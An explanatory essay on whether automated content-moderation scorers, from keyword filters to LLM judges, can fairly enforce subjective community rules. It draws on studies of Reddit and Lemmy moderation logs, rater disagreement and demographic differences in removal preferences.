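# Can an automated scorer be fair when the norms it enforces are subjective?

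## What does an automated scorer of community rules do, and what would make it fair?

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on a website, forum or social network, and what happens to the people whose posts are removed. Volunteers do most of this work in small communities, while employees and contractors do it for the large platforms. An automated scorer is a program that takes over part of the work. It rates a text against a rule, and the rating leads to an action, such as removing the text or sending it to a human moderator. Some rules are mechanical, but sensible people often disagree about whether a comment breaks a rule such as "be civil" or a ban on "trolling".

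By late 2026, these scorers are in common use. York and McSherry (2026), writing for the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, call automation a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech. Meta reportedly wants AI to take over more than 90% of review work for some formats by the end of the year (The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, 2026). Reddit has tested an AI rule-enforcement tool in over 700 communities (Horne, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, 2026).

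### From the rule to the removal

A local news forum might include "Be civil" among its rules. A member asks a question that the article under discussion answers in its second paragraph, and another member replies, "Did you even read the article, genius?"

Before a program can rate that reply, somebody has to decide what to measure. The forum's owner might write a rubric, which is a set of criteria with a scale and a cut-off, or pick a ready-made stand-in for incivility. A common one is toxicity, which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "likely to make someone leave a discussion". (Perspective is a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017.) The scorer then returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. The owner has also set a threshold and chosen what happens when a score exceeds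 it. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) defines such systems by this sequence of classification, decision and consequence, and distinguishes hard consequences, such as removal, from soft ones, such as flagging a post or ranking it lower.

Suppose the reply scores 0.55. It disappears at once if the owner sets the removal threshold at 0.5 but stays if the threshold is 0.9, even though the comment and the rule are the same. Owners can also attach different actions to different thresholds. A Perspective plugin for the forum software Discourse has one setting that flags posts and another that asks authors, before they post, whether they are sure.

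A score of 0.55 is harder to interpret. A copy of Perspective's documentation hosted by modsys explains a very high score as a comment that nine out of ten people would consider toxic. The same passage suggests that publishers with large teams spend extra time on scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is "uncertain". A score in the middle of the scale could therefore reflect disagreement among readers or a weakness in the model. If the score estimates the share of readers who would object, 0.55 may be an accurate estimate that readers are split about evenly, and a better model would not push it towards 0 or 1. The reply would then be a contested case, meaning a text on which informed, attentive people give different verdicts. But a model that handles sarcasm badly could also return 0.55, and the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation applies.

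To call a score wrong, we need something to compare it with, usually the verdicts of raters, people who judge texts so that others can train or test a scorer. Suppose the owner shows the reply to five raters, and three of them call it civil. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard practice as taking the majority's verdict and hoping that it matches the truth. That verdict becomes the reference label, which developers treat as the correct answer and often call "ground truth". If the label is "civil", removing the reply is a false positive, because the scorer flagged a text that the label clears. A false negative is a text that the label condemns but the scorer lets through. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), which deals with hate speech, calls systematic errors in these two directions over-moderation and under-moderation, respectively. Raising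 the threshold generally reduces false positives and increases false negatives.

If a stricter rater replaced one of the three lenient ones, the label would flip, and removing the same reply would be a correct decision. The error rate on cases like this sarcastic reply therefore depends on which raters the owner happened to ask. Many other errors don't depend on the choice of raters. For example, the Discourse plugin's documentation describes a message telling a friend that the writer loves him, with a swear word in the middle. The default settings flag it, and hardly anyone would defend that.

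### Three kinds of scorer

Keyword filters are the oldest kind. They check posts against a list of forbidden words or patterns that moderators maintain. Reddit's AutoModerator mostly works this way. The filter passes the "genius" reply unless somebody has put "genius" on the list, in which case it also catches sincere compliments that use the word. Gorwa and colleagues describe how members work out the list and change their spelling to avoid it, how filters catch acceptable uses of listed words, and how a crude filter flags "association" because it begins with "ass". Still, anyone who can see the list can tell exactly why a post disappeared, an advantage that later kinds of scorer lack.

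A classifier uses examples instead of the list. Developers collect many comments, raters label each one, and a learning algorithm finds statistical patterns that go with the labels. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, describes its toxicity model as scoring a text by its similarity to comments that people have called toxic. The score doesn't depend on the forum's own rule, so if the owner changed "Be civil" to "Insults are allowed", the reply would still score 0.55. The standard comes from the people who labelled the comments. For example, Perspective's developers trained some experimental models on comments tagged by the *New York Times* moderation team. One of these models estimates how likely that team would be to reject a comment, according to the documentation of the *perspective package*. A gaming forum that adopted it would be applying a newspaper's standards.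 *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017) warned early on that scorers of this kind have to work across "normatively contestable boundaries" and that they inherit the particular norms of their raters.

The third kind is the LLM judge, a large language model that receives the rule along with the comment and returns a verdict or a score. *Collective Intelligence Online* (Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Jigsaw moved in this direction after Perspective's users complained that its general-purpose classifiers missed harms specific to their communities. Jigsaw's newer tool, Customizable Attributes, lets a community enter its guidelines in ordinary language and scores how well a comment fits them. Changing the rule can change the next score without retraining. Perspective closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites evolving AI capabilities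 and lower demand for a standalone tool.

In principle, an LLM judge solves the problem of the ignored rule. But "Be civil" doesn't specify whether "genius" is civil, so the model has to decide using what it learned about civility in training. The forum's owner chose neither that training nor the people whose writing and ratings went into it.

### Four things people mean by "subjective"

Almost nobody calls the rule "Titles must not exceed 100 characters" subjective, yet communities list such rules beside rules about conduct. In *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) examined 1,000 subreddits, the self-governing communities that make up Reddit. They found 3,789 rules in the 523 that had any, and sorted them into 24 overlapping types, including formatting, reposting, harassment and trolling. If two moderators disagree about whether a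 title is too long, one of them has miscounted. They might argue over whether an emoji is one character or two, but they can choose either answer without being unfair to anyone. Members may think the limit is silly and still agree on which titles break it.

"Be civil" differs from the title rule in four ways, and people use the word "subjective" for all of them.

The rule is too vague to settle whether civility excludes sarcasm or only name-calling, or whether "genius" counts as name-calling. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, lists underspecified tasks as one cause, because raters who fill the gap differently will diverge systematically even if each is careful. More specific wording can help. A rule against "insulting another member's intelligence" would probably cover the reply.

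The scorer may lack context. If the two members are old friends who tease each other daily, the reply reads differently, but a scorer that receives one comment at a time doesn't have that information. Abonizio and colleagues studied 13 online communities through interviews and observation and found that moderators routinely looked well beyond the text. In one subreddit, a senior moderator removed the phrase "snitches get stitches" from a heated thread because it had set off fights there before. In another, on gender and identity, a long personal story included the words "I'm a real woman". On its own, the phrase could just as well have been an affirmation, but a moderator looked up the author's history, found activity in anti-trans communities, and read it as a jab at trans women.

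People's values also differ. Two moderators can agree on what "civil" means and know the whole history of the thread, and one may still think a sharp answer to a lazy question is acceptable for the sake of lively debate. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) provides some evidence that this difference is separate from how harsh a comment seems. The study analysed the judgments of 16,221 US respondents on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. When judging the same comments, women asked for removal more often than men did, and Asian respondents more often than white respondents, yet neither women nor Asian respondents rated the comments as more toxic.

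Finally, the property may depend on the reader. If incivility means whatever drives people out of a discussion, a comment can drive out one reader and amuse another. Neither is mistaken, and they aren't disagreeing, because each reaction is a fact only about the reader who has it. Perspective's definition of toxicity depends on the reader in this way, since it refers to "someone" leaving without specifying who. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that whether people rate a comment as toxic correlates with whether they have been harassed and whether they belong to a group that harassers often target. A moderator who wants a single answer has to decide whose reaction counts.

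Zhang and colleagues call disagreement reducible if it shrinks as raters get more context, expertise and time. Other disagreement remains however much raters are told. Of these sources, missing context is reducible, while differing values and differing reactions mostly are not. Vagueness is harder to classify. Tightening "be civil" to "no name-calling" will make raters agree more, but partly by overruling the members who thought sarcasm was uncivil too, so the new wording also decides a question of values. Some disagreement has nothing to do with the rule. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks, so a split vote is weak evidence that a norm is in dispute.

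### Four claims to fairness

Chen and Lee describe moderation as adjudicating between the targets of harmful speech, the speakers who may face sanctions, and the wider community whose norms are at stake. Each party could fairly complain about a scorer. A further complaint is about how the decision was made, regardless of the outcome.

Speakers can demand equal treatment, meaning that comparable comments get the same decision whoever writes them and no group loses more of its harmless posts than another. Researchers have turned this demand into several formal criteria. Readers can demand equal protection, so that the scorer catches comments that drive them away as reliably as those that drive away others. One system can fail both speakers and readers. According to leaked Meta documents cited by EFF, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language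 content 77 percent of the time, while its systems missed much hate speech that its own policies banned.

The community can demand that the scorer apply the community's own norm. By that standard, a scorer for a forum of sarcastic regulars should allow "genius", even if most people elsewhere would object. Anyone whose post is removed can demand a fair procedure, including a rule they could have read beforehand, a reason, and a way to contest the result. York and McSherry make similar demands. They want companies to automate removals only where they are highly confident that the process is accurate, and to give users clear and accessible ways to get support.

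A scorer that improves on one of these can get worse on another. In the simplest case, lowering the threshold protects more readers from contempt but also removes more speakers' harmless jokes. Different readers' interests can also conflict. When Chen and Lee simulated moderation teams with different mixes of members, giving a group more seats reduced the toxicity that group perceived, often with smaller reductions for everyone else.

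Fidelity to a community's norm can conflict with protecting people. Suppose the news forum really has always been sarcastic. A newcomer who has had years of online abuse reads the "genius" reply and leaves, as others like her have done. The people who remain don't mind the sarcasm, and a faithful scorer would enforce their norm. Treating speakers equally can also conflict with considering context. The moderator removed "I'm a real woman" because of who had written it, and another member could have posted the same words without having them removed. Whether that is unequal treatment depends on whether a comment's meaning includes its author's history, which a scorer that sees only text excludes by default.

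Fair procedure can also conflict with fidelity to a community's norms. Abonizio and colleagues spent time on a Discord server about unidentified flying objects whose written rules forbid spam and personal attacks. The server also has a "conflict-resolution" channel where members call each other names, sometimes for hours, with the moderators' approval. Implicit rules still forbid racist slurs and bullying there. All 13 communities had some similar outlet. The researchers ask whether a model should follow the published rules or the norms that moderators actually enforce. A scorer that followed the published rules would empty the channel, while one that followed the moderators' practice would allow the quarrels but remove other posts under a rule that members had no chance to read.

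## Can a model apply a rule the way its community means it?

Wherever people moderate, a community rule's wording differs to some degree from the pattern of decisions moderators make under it. The Discord server about unidentified flying objects is an unusually clear case. Anyone can read the wording, but to find the pattern, researchers have mostly turned to records of what moderators removed.

### Reading a norm from removals

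In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) did this for 97 large subreddits. They started with comments from 2016 and 2017 that earlier researchers had saved as they were posted and checked for removal a day later. They added other comments from the same period so that half the data were removed comments, and trained a separate classifier for each community.

An ordinary classifier scores a whole comment without showing which words mattered. Kim and colleagues used classifiers that cut a random stretch out of each comment, score the stretch and the remainder separately, and add the two scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. Because each community's classifier learns to score fragments, it can also score a phrase on its own, giving a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the phrase points to removal in that community. The researchers ran the same list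 of phrases through the classifiers and compared the results.

Communities that forbid incivility can mean different things by it. The phrase "fucked up" scored 0.93 in r/history but 0.51 in r/politics, which means it was almost no use to the classifier there. "Do you speak english" scored 0.55 in r/history but 0.94 in r/politics, where members were using it to accuse each other of being Russian spies. Because r/history objected more to swearing and r/politics more to that insinuation, no single cut-off on a general toxicity score would reproduce both communities' norms.

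Other rules varied too. Place names such as "Utah" scored unusually high in r/Games, which Kim and colleagues interpret as strict enforcement of the common ban on off-topic comments. Some game titles and company names also scored high. The researchers read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, which a member could hardly have predicted from a rule against low-quality comments.

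But a high score doesn't prove that moderators object to the phrase itself. In r/fantasyfootball, "should I use" was a strong sign of removal, probably because the community bans separate threads about a member's own team. The phrase is harmless in the right thread, but the data didn't include the thread, so the researchers couldn't check this.

The word "mod" caused a more serious problem. Kim and colleagues had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, and 16 of 60 classifiers flagged all 50. The removal records partly explain this. In 16% of the subreddits, moderators had removed over 90% of the comments in the dataset that contained the word. This overstates the rate on Reddit, because half the comments in the dataset had been removed, whereas moderators remove only about 5% of all Reddit comments. Adjusted for that difference, nine removed comments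 for every one kept becomes about nine for every 19 kept, so moderators would be removing roughly a third of the comments that mention them. That is still a lot, and a classifier trained on these records may remove a polite question about who the moderators are.

Removal records show what moderators did, including habits they might not defend if asked, but not whether members share the moderators' view.

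### Ways to give a model the local norm

To compare methods, we need a measure of accuracy that a lazy scorer can't exploit. If moderators remove 5% of comments, a scorer that never removes anything is right 95% of the time. Researchers often use F1 instead. Suppose moderators removed 50 of 100 comments, and a scorer flags 40 comments, 30 of which are among the 50. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, is 30/40, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the removed comments that it caught, is 30/50, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

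2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The same calculation for the comments that stayed up gives about 0.73. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results, here 0.70, so approvals and removals count equally. Tossing a coin gives a macro-F1 of about 0.5 on an evenly split set of cases, and removing everything gives 0.33.

The easiest way to convey a norm to an LLM judge is to put the community's rules in its prompt. Kim and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT, which averaged an F1 of 0.56 when the prompt asked only whether a Reddit comment would be deleted, and 0.70 when the prompt also named the subreddit. With the official rules in the prompt, it averaged 0.68, so including them did no better on average than naming the subreddit alone.

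The researchers suggest two reasons. About 70% of violations are things like incivility, hate speech and spam, which the model already treats as unwelcome. For more specific rules, the wording often leaves out the criterion moderators apply. The prompts may also have contributed. In one, the researchers asked whether moderators would delete the comment, and in the other, whether the rules prohibited it. Those questions have different correct answers where practice differs from the rules, but the researchers scored both against practice.

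The rules did help in some communities with unusual standards. They raised ChatGPT's F1 from 0.32 to 0.48 in r/fantasyfootball and from 0.72 to 0.80 in r/conspiracy. Classifiers trained on those communities' own removals did better, scoring 0.82 and 0.90. A current model would probably interpret the rules better than the one tested, but it couldn't learn unwritten criteria from them.

Examples can convey such a criterion. The owner of the news forum could show the LLM judge ten sarcastic replies that moderators kept and ten that they removed, then ask it to treat the "genius" reply consistently with them. A new forum can collect 20 decisions within days. But with so few examples, the removed replies might all happen to contain swear words, and the model may conclude that the forum objects to swearing. A moderator who dislikes sarcasm could also set the standard for the whole team by choosing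 the examples.

Training on moderation logs uses far more decisions. Kim and colleagues had about 18,000 comments for the typical community. Classifiers trained on each community's own data averaged an F1 of 0.81 across the 97 subreddits, compared with 0.73 for one classifier trained on pooled data from 60 of them. The difference roughly indicates how much local practice matters. However, a new forum has no log to train on, and a classifier trained on old removals doesn't reflect later changes to the rules.

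In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues tried to solve both problems with a pair of models called ModQ. Both learn from many communities and receive a community's full list of rules with every comment. ModQ-Select, the more accurate of the two, scores the comment against each rule and picks the best fit. ModQ-Extract marks the passage in the list that applies. When training ModQ-Extract, the researchers shuffled and renumbered the rules and sometimes deleted one, so that the model couldn't succeed by memorising, for example, that people usually break rule 3.

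Much of the data came from Lemmy, a network of volunteer-run communities that resembles Reddit and publishes its moderation logs. The researchers collected 19,016 removed comments and 21,518 others from 413 communities, along with the rules in force at each removal. ModQ-Select had a macro-F1 of about 0.87 at deciding whether a comment broke any rule. It scored 0.97 for rules against doxxing (publishing someone's private details), 0.89 for trolling, 0.87 for incivility and 0.76 for formatting.

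The model does better on trolling than on formatting, and much of its trolling score probably comes from vocabulary. A baseline that only weighs the words in a comment reached 0.87 for trolling on the same data. On Reddit data, however, the baseline scored only 0.49 for trolling, compared with 0.80 for ModQ-Select.

To test how models handle new forums and new rules, Samory and colleagues also withheld 20 communities from training and, separately, 20 rules. Every model did worse on them. ModQ still outperformed earlier systems in nearly all categories, so a forum without a log could reasonably start with it, though it would probably match that forum's moderators less closely than it matched those in the training data. ModQ also identifies which rule a comment may have broken, so a moderator can check whether it did. The researchers suggest that communities could also use the model to try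 out a proposed rule before adopting it.

The high scores should be read with some caution because of how the researchers chose the comments. They excluded mass removals and removals that moderators later reversed, and kept only removals for which a moderator had given a reason. They compared these with a random sample of comments that had stayed up, and most comments on any forum are not close to breaking a rule. This is a sensible way to get clean training data, but it leaves out many contested cases. Samory and colleagues recommend using the models to flag comments, not to decide alone, because even expert moderators disagree about whether a rule applies.

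### When moderators overrule each other

Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied those disagreements in *The Gray Area*. They collected 4.3 million log entries from 24 subreddits that publish their moderation logs, covering about 3.7 million comments over five years. They grouped every approval and removal of the same comment into a case, and called the case disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions. In one example, the keyword filter AutoModerator removed a comment, a human moderator restored it, and a second human removed it again. The researchers used the last action in each case as the reference label.

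By their count, about one case in seven was disputed. This is only an indirect measure of how often moderators disagree about a norm. Many disputes are a person correcting a bot, which makes the figure too high. It may also be too low, because "undisputed" only means that nobody reversed the decision. Most comments had a single action (there were 4.3 million actions on 3.7 million comments), so nobody knows what a second moderator would have done.

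Bots took 44% of all logged actions. In disputes, bots that acted first removed the comment 95% of the time, while humans who acted first approved it 69% of the time. Alipour and colleagues report that 46% of disputed cases included a bot, but also that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a human. Although these figures are inconsistent, both imply that bots contributed to a large share of the disputes.

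Many of the bots' mistakes had nothing to do with subjective norms. AutoModerator removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". It removed another in which the writer cheerfully called themselves a "europoor", because the word was on a list of racist terms. Some communities fixed such errors more often than others. In political subreddits, filters removed comments for words like "idiot" even when the writers were describing themselves, and moderators rarely reversed those removals.

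To find out which rules caused disputes, the researchers sorted the usable reasons that moderators or bots had recorded for about 594,000 comments. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech accounted for 9% of disputed cases, brigading (members of one subreddit descending on another to disrupt it) for 8%, harassment for 7% and suicide for 1.5%. These four and doxxing also made up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones. Formatting rules made up about 11% of undisputed cases and caused few disputes. The percentages show each rule's share of cases, not how often moderators disagree when applying it, but they fit the idea that moderators argue most about rules that depend on intent or context. The same words in the "genius" reply, for example, could be trolling or irritation.

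When two human moderators disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. The gap could equally mean that senior moderators feel freer to overrule junior ones, and the researchers acknowledge elsewhere that disputes can be an exercise of power.

They then tested six language models on 24,000 cases, 1,000 from each subreddit, with equal numbers of disputed and undisputed cases and of removals and approvals. Each model received the subreddit's name, description and rules along with the comment, and had to choose between approving and removing it. The macro-F1 scores were as follows:

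| Model | Human decision, undisputed | Dispute involving a bot | Dispute between humans | Bot decision, undisputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The best models did about as well as chance on disputes between humans. This comparison is approximate because the researchers balanced approvals and removals across all disputed cases, not within each column. The models did much better on disputes involving bots. In those cases, a person had usually restored a comment that a filter had caught, and the filter's mistake was often obvious from the text. An LLM judge could therefore undo many keyword errors even if it couldn't help with contested norms.

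The first column may be the more surprising one. A score of 0.61 is poor for decisions that nobody reversed, and far below ModQ's 0.87. Part of the gap comes from training, since ModQ learned from thousands of moderators' decisions and these models had only the rules. The comments were also harder. A moderator had looked at each approved comment in the log and chosen to keep it, so it was probably closer to breaking a rule than a random comment on Lemmy. Almost 40% of the comments in the full log were there because moderators had acted on the entire thread. If the sample included such comments, their own text may have had nothing to do with the decision.

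Alipour and colleagues also measured how much the text helps to predict the outcome. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the moderators' decisions and calculated a quantity called pointwise V-information for each comment:

PVI = log₂(probability of the actual decision, given the comment) − log₂(probability of that decision without the comment)

Suppose the model gives removal a probability of 0.5 without the comment's text, and moderators did remove the comment. If adding the text raises the probability to 0.8, the PVI is about 0.7. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the PVI is about −2.3, so the text was misleading. One comment that moderators disputed and finally removed said only that, after the smoke cleared, something "was a good experiment". Its PVI was −2.9, so the model gave removal a probability of about 7%. Most people who saw only that sentence would presumably have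 made the same mistake. Disputes between humans generally had lower PVI than undisputed human decisions.

The researchers conclude from this and the model results that disputed cases are inherently harder, and Alipour and colleagues call work on better models for them "unpromising". The evidence for that is weaker than it seems, because PVI measures what one small model could learn from the comment alone. It can't distinguish a case that is hard because the thread is missing from one that is hard because moderators have different values. A stronger model with access to the thread and the author's history might predict many cases of the first kind.

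When moderators' values conflict, the reference label is whatever the last moderator did, so a model that predicted it better would mainly be predicting which colleague prevails. That could be useful to a team that trusts its senior members, but it wouldn't make the decision fairer to the person whose comment is removed.

Local practice also affected these results. The researchers modelled how often Llama 70B agreed with individual human moderators in disputed cases. The baseline probability of agreement ran from 46% to 60% across a typical range of communities. The same model with the same kind of prompt can therefore suit one community noticeably better than another.

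The study's one-in-seven figure may not hold for a quiet hobby forum or for one that now uses an LLM judge. Its communities volunteered to publish their logs, and most, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, deal with politics or other controversial subjects. The logs stop on November 30, 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and the bots in them were largely keyword filters. All six models are also well behind those available in late 2026. Newer models may have improved on the undisputed cases, where moderators' decisions are a fairly stable target, but greater ability doesn't settle which of two disagreeing moderators is right.

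### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit is now giving an LLM judge the role that AutoModerator played in those logs. Horne reports that Reddit's Rules Hub, which opened to all newly created subreddits in August 2026, judges whether a post or comment matches the "intent" of a rule. Moderators still write the rules. According to Reddit's announcement, quoted in Social Media Today's *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (2026), they also choose which rules the system enforces and whether it queues, filters or removes a post that breaks one. They can test a rule on older posts before turning it on, and later read logs that explain why the system acted.

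The written rules alone weren't enough for ChatGPT to identify what moderators in r/fantasyfootball removed, so a promise to apply a rule's "intent" is ambitious. The trial run on older posts is therefore probably the most valuable of these controls, since moderators can compare the system's decisions with their own and rewrite the rule where they differ. It works best when the moderators agree with each other. If one would keep the "genius" reply and another would remove it, the result depends on who runs the trial.

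Reddit has said little in public about accuracy. Its announcements mention months of testing, but Horne, Social Media Today and The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) report no error rates from those tests, and neither does Reddit's September 10 changelog, reproduced in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026). Hundreds of communities took part, which shows that moderators were willing to try the tool, but not how often it agreed with them or how many harmless posts it removed. Social Media Today says false positives may increase as people review fewer posts themselves, though it also notes Reddit's assurance that human oversight will remain high.

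Some moderators have objected to Reddit's plan to move enforcement away from AutoModerator. Scott, in *Reddit mods*, a short secondhand news brief, quotes one who called AutoModerator "load bearing" and said Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. Another told Reddit to stop fixing things that weren't broken. Scott reports that Reddit's vice-president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, but said migration was still the goal. Horne likewise reports Reddit's statement that Rules Hub isn't ready to take over in larger or more complicated communities. The Next Web adds that Reddit has promised to leave existing enforcement alone until it has tested and proven the replacements with moderators.

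The moderator's count of two rules in eight concerns coverage, which Reddit has since tried to improve. In September it gave more communities access and said a better model could handle some rules Rules Hub hadn't supported before. Reddit said that rules that had been off might now turn on, and that it would contact affected communities first. That notice may be enough for a rule about post titles, but for "be civil" the moderators would also need to see which of their members' comments the new model would remove.

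## Whose judgments become the standard?

A particular group of people supplies the standard, whether moderators check Rules Hub against their own past decisions or developers train a classifier on labelled comments. Some of these people's verdicts are accidental errors that don't reflect what they think, and we have to separate those out before asking whose views a scorer should follow.

### Slips and stable opinions

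Three of five raters called the "genius" reply civil. Showing all five the reply again a few weeks later is the simplest way to find out what the split means. If the two who objected now call it civil, the disagreement was probably noise, but if all five give the same answers as before, they really do disagree.

Noise alone can produce many split votes, so vote counts can suggest disagreement where raters actually agree. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each rater has a settled opinion but departs from it at random with probability e. Two ratings by the same person then differ with probability 2e(1 − e). An e of about 0.15 gives the 25% inconsistency rate that Xu and Jurgens cite. If five raters all consider a comment civil, the chance that at least one of them calls it uncivil is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 55%, and the chance that at least two do is about one in six.

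In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues used raters' consistency with themselves to correct for this. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes the method as taking each rater's stable opinion, or "primary label", as the correct answer for that rater and then recalculating the usual accuracy measures. If the stable opinions on the "genius" reply still favor "civil" three to two, a scorer that returns "civil" is right under a majority label, but under Gordon and colleagues' method it is right for three raters and wrong for two. No model that returns a single verdict could do better on that comment.

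A stable opinion can still be a mistaken one. A rater who never notices sarcasm will call "genius" civil every time. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate more sources of variation by treating the label that rater i gives text j on occasion t as a function of several parts:

label = f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

Here μⱼ is people's shared reading of the text, and δᵢⱼ is the rater's lasting departure from it. The other terms affect how reliably raters express what they believe: βⱼ is the difficulty of the text, ρᵢ is a tendency the rater shows across many texts, and σᵢⱼₜ is chance variation on a given occasion.

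Chew and colleagues illustrate the parts with invented examples. One rater always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, which is a difference of interpretation (δ). Nobody can tell whether "Oh, that's just perfect" is sincere, so both raters keep changing their minds (β). A rater who considers sarcasm offensive regularly fails to spot it in remarks like "Whatever you say, boss" (ρ). A rater may also press the wrong button once (σ).

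Chew and colleagues tested the framework on a task far from moderation, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four raters labelled 500 items and explained their choices. Two months later, they judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were, and approved about 90% of them. Approval depended on the item and the judge's strictness, but some pairs of raters also endorsed each other's reasoning unusually often or rarely. The researchers take this as a sign of stable differences in interpretation. The evidence is thin because there were only four raters, and the 16 pairings include each rater judging their own earlier work, which could create some of the pattern. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that two raters may agree because they share a bad shortcut.

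Chew and colleagues' framework classes a rater's general strictness under ρ, with the measurement errors. That seems right for a sentence-logic task. But when the norm is "be civil", a moderator who is strict about every insult may believe that forums should be gentler, and no number of repeat ratings will show whether that belief is an error.

### How much do raters agree?

Most datasets have no repeat ratings, so researchers usually report how far different raters agree. The raw percentage flatters raters who hardly ever remove anything, much as raw accuracy flatters a scorer that never does. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

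α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of pairs of verdicts on the same text that differ. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if all the verdicts were shuffled among the texts. Suppose two moderators each remove 10 of the same 100 comments. Two verdicts drawn at random differ about 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If the moderators actually differ on 10 comments, alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.18, or about 0.44. If they differ on 18, alpha is 0, even though they agree on the other 82. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative alpha means that raters disagree more than they would by chance.

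In the data that Chen and Lee used to study who asks for removals, raters agreed little (alpha was 0.14), partly because the people who built the dataset deliberately included many comments that divide raters.

Experience doesn't necessarily make raters agree more. For *PerspectiveMod*, Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025) spent nine months recruiting five people with professional or research experience of moderation, then asked them which of 225 comments needed a moderator. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.04. The five experts flagged fewer than 30% of the comments, while some trained crowdworkers on the same task flagged up to 90%. In one comment, a user on a Reddit debating forum sarcastically apologised "for not being up to your standards", and three-quarters of all the raters thought it needed a moderator.

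The experts had to consider more than whether a comment broke a rule, because a moderator in this study could also step in to clarify an argument or steer people back to the topic. They differed over which of these jobs mattered most, so they may have been applying different ideas of what a moderator is for. An alpha of 0.04 shows that the raters didn't supply a single standard, but a developer would still have to find out why, since carelessness could produce the same result.

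### What a majority vote removes

The usual majority label works very well against slips, where a rater's label doesn't match their own opinion. If raters slip 15% of the time, a single rater mislabels 15% of the comments that everybody sees the same way, but the majority of five mislabels fewer than 3%. With 25 raters, such errors almost disappear.

Now suppose nobody slips, but 30% of the community sincerely considers sarcasm uncivil. If p is the share of people who hold a view and n is the (odd) number of raters picked at random, the chance that the view wins the vote is

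P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. For p = 0.3, a single rater returns the minority's verdict 30% of the time. Five raters return it about 16% of the time, and 25 raters about 2%. Adding raters thus removes the minority's view by the same arithmetic that removes the slips. The labels become more consistent, and a developer who checks only their consistency will think they have improved.

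Following the majority can be fair. The forum has to either keep the "genius" reply or remove it, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to decide. If the 30% who disagreed were different people each time, everyone would be on the winning side of most votes. The complaint is stronger if the same members keep losing, or if the raters don't resemble the community.

### Whom does each pool of moderators protect?

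Chen and Lee tried to measure both problems. They recruited respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and collected 501,540 ratings, about five per comment. Respondents rated each comment from 0, "not at all toxic", to 4, "extremely toxic", and then said whether it should stay, whether it should be removed, or whether the decision depended on context. Chen and Lee counted only the unconditional calls for removal.

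After the researchers adjusted for age, education and politics, the groups differed modestly in how often they wanted divisive comments removed. The predicted rate was 33% for women and 30% for men, and 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents and 31% for everyone else. Asian respondents had the highest rate, at 39%, followed by Black respondents at 35%.

The researchers then simulated moderation. In each run they drew a team of 20 respondents with a chosen demographic mix and collected the comments that at least one of them had rated. One team member who had rated a comment, picked at random, decided its fate. Chen and Lee then looked at the surviving comments through the eyes of each group of readers, using that group's own toxicity ratings, and calculated how much the average had fallen:

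protection = (average toxicity before − average toxicity after) / average toxicity before

Across 2,000 repetitions for each team mix, women's protection fell from 22.5% to 12% as men's share of the team rose from 10% to 90%. LGB readers were less protected than others until LGB people made up about 40% of the team. They are about 6% of the population, according to a national survey.

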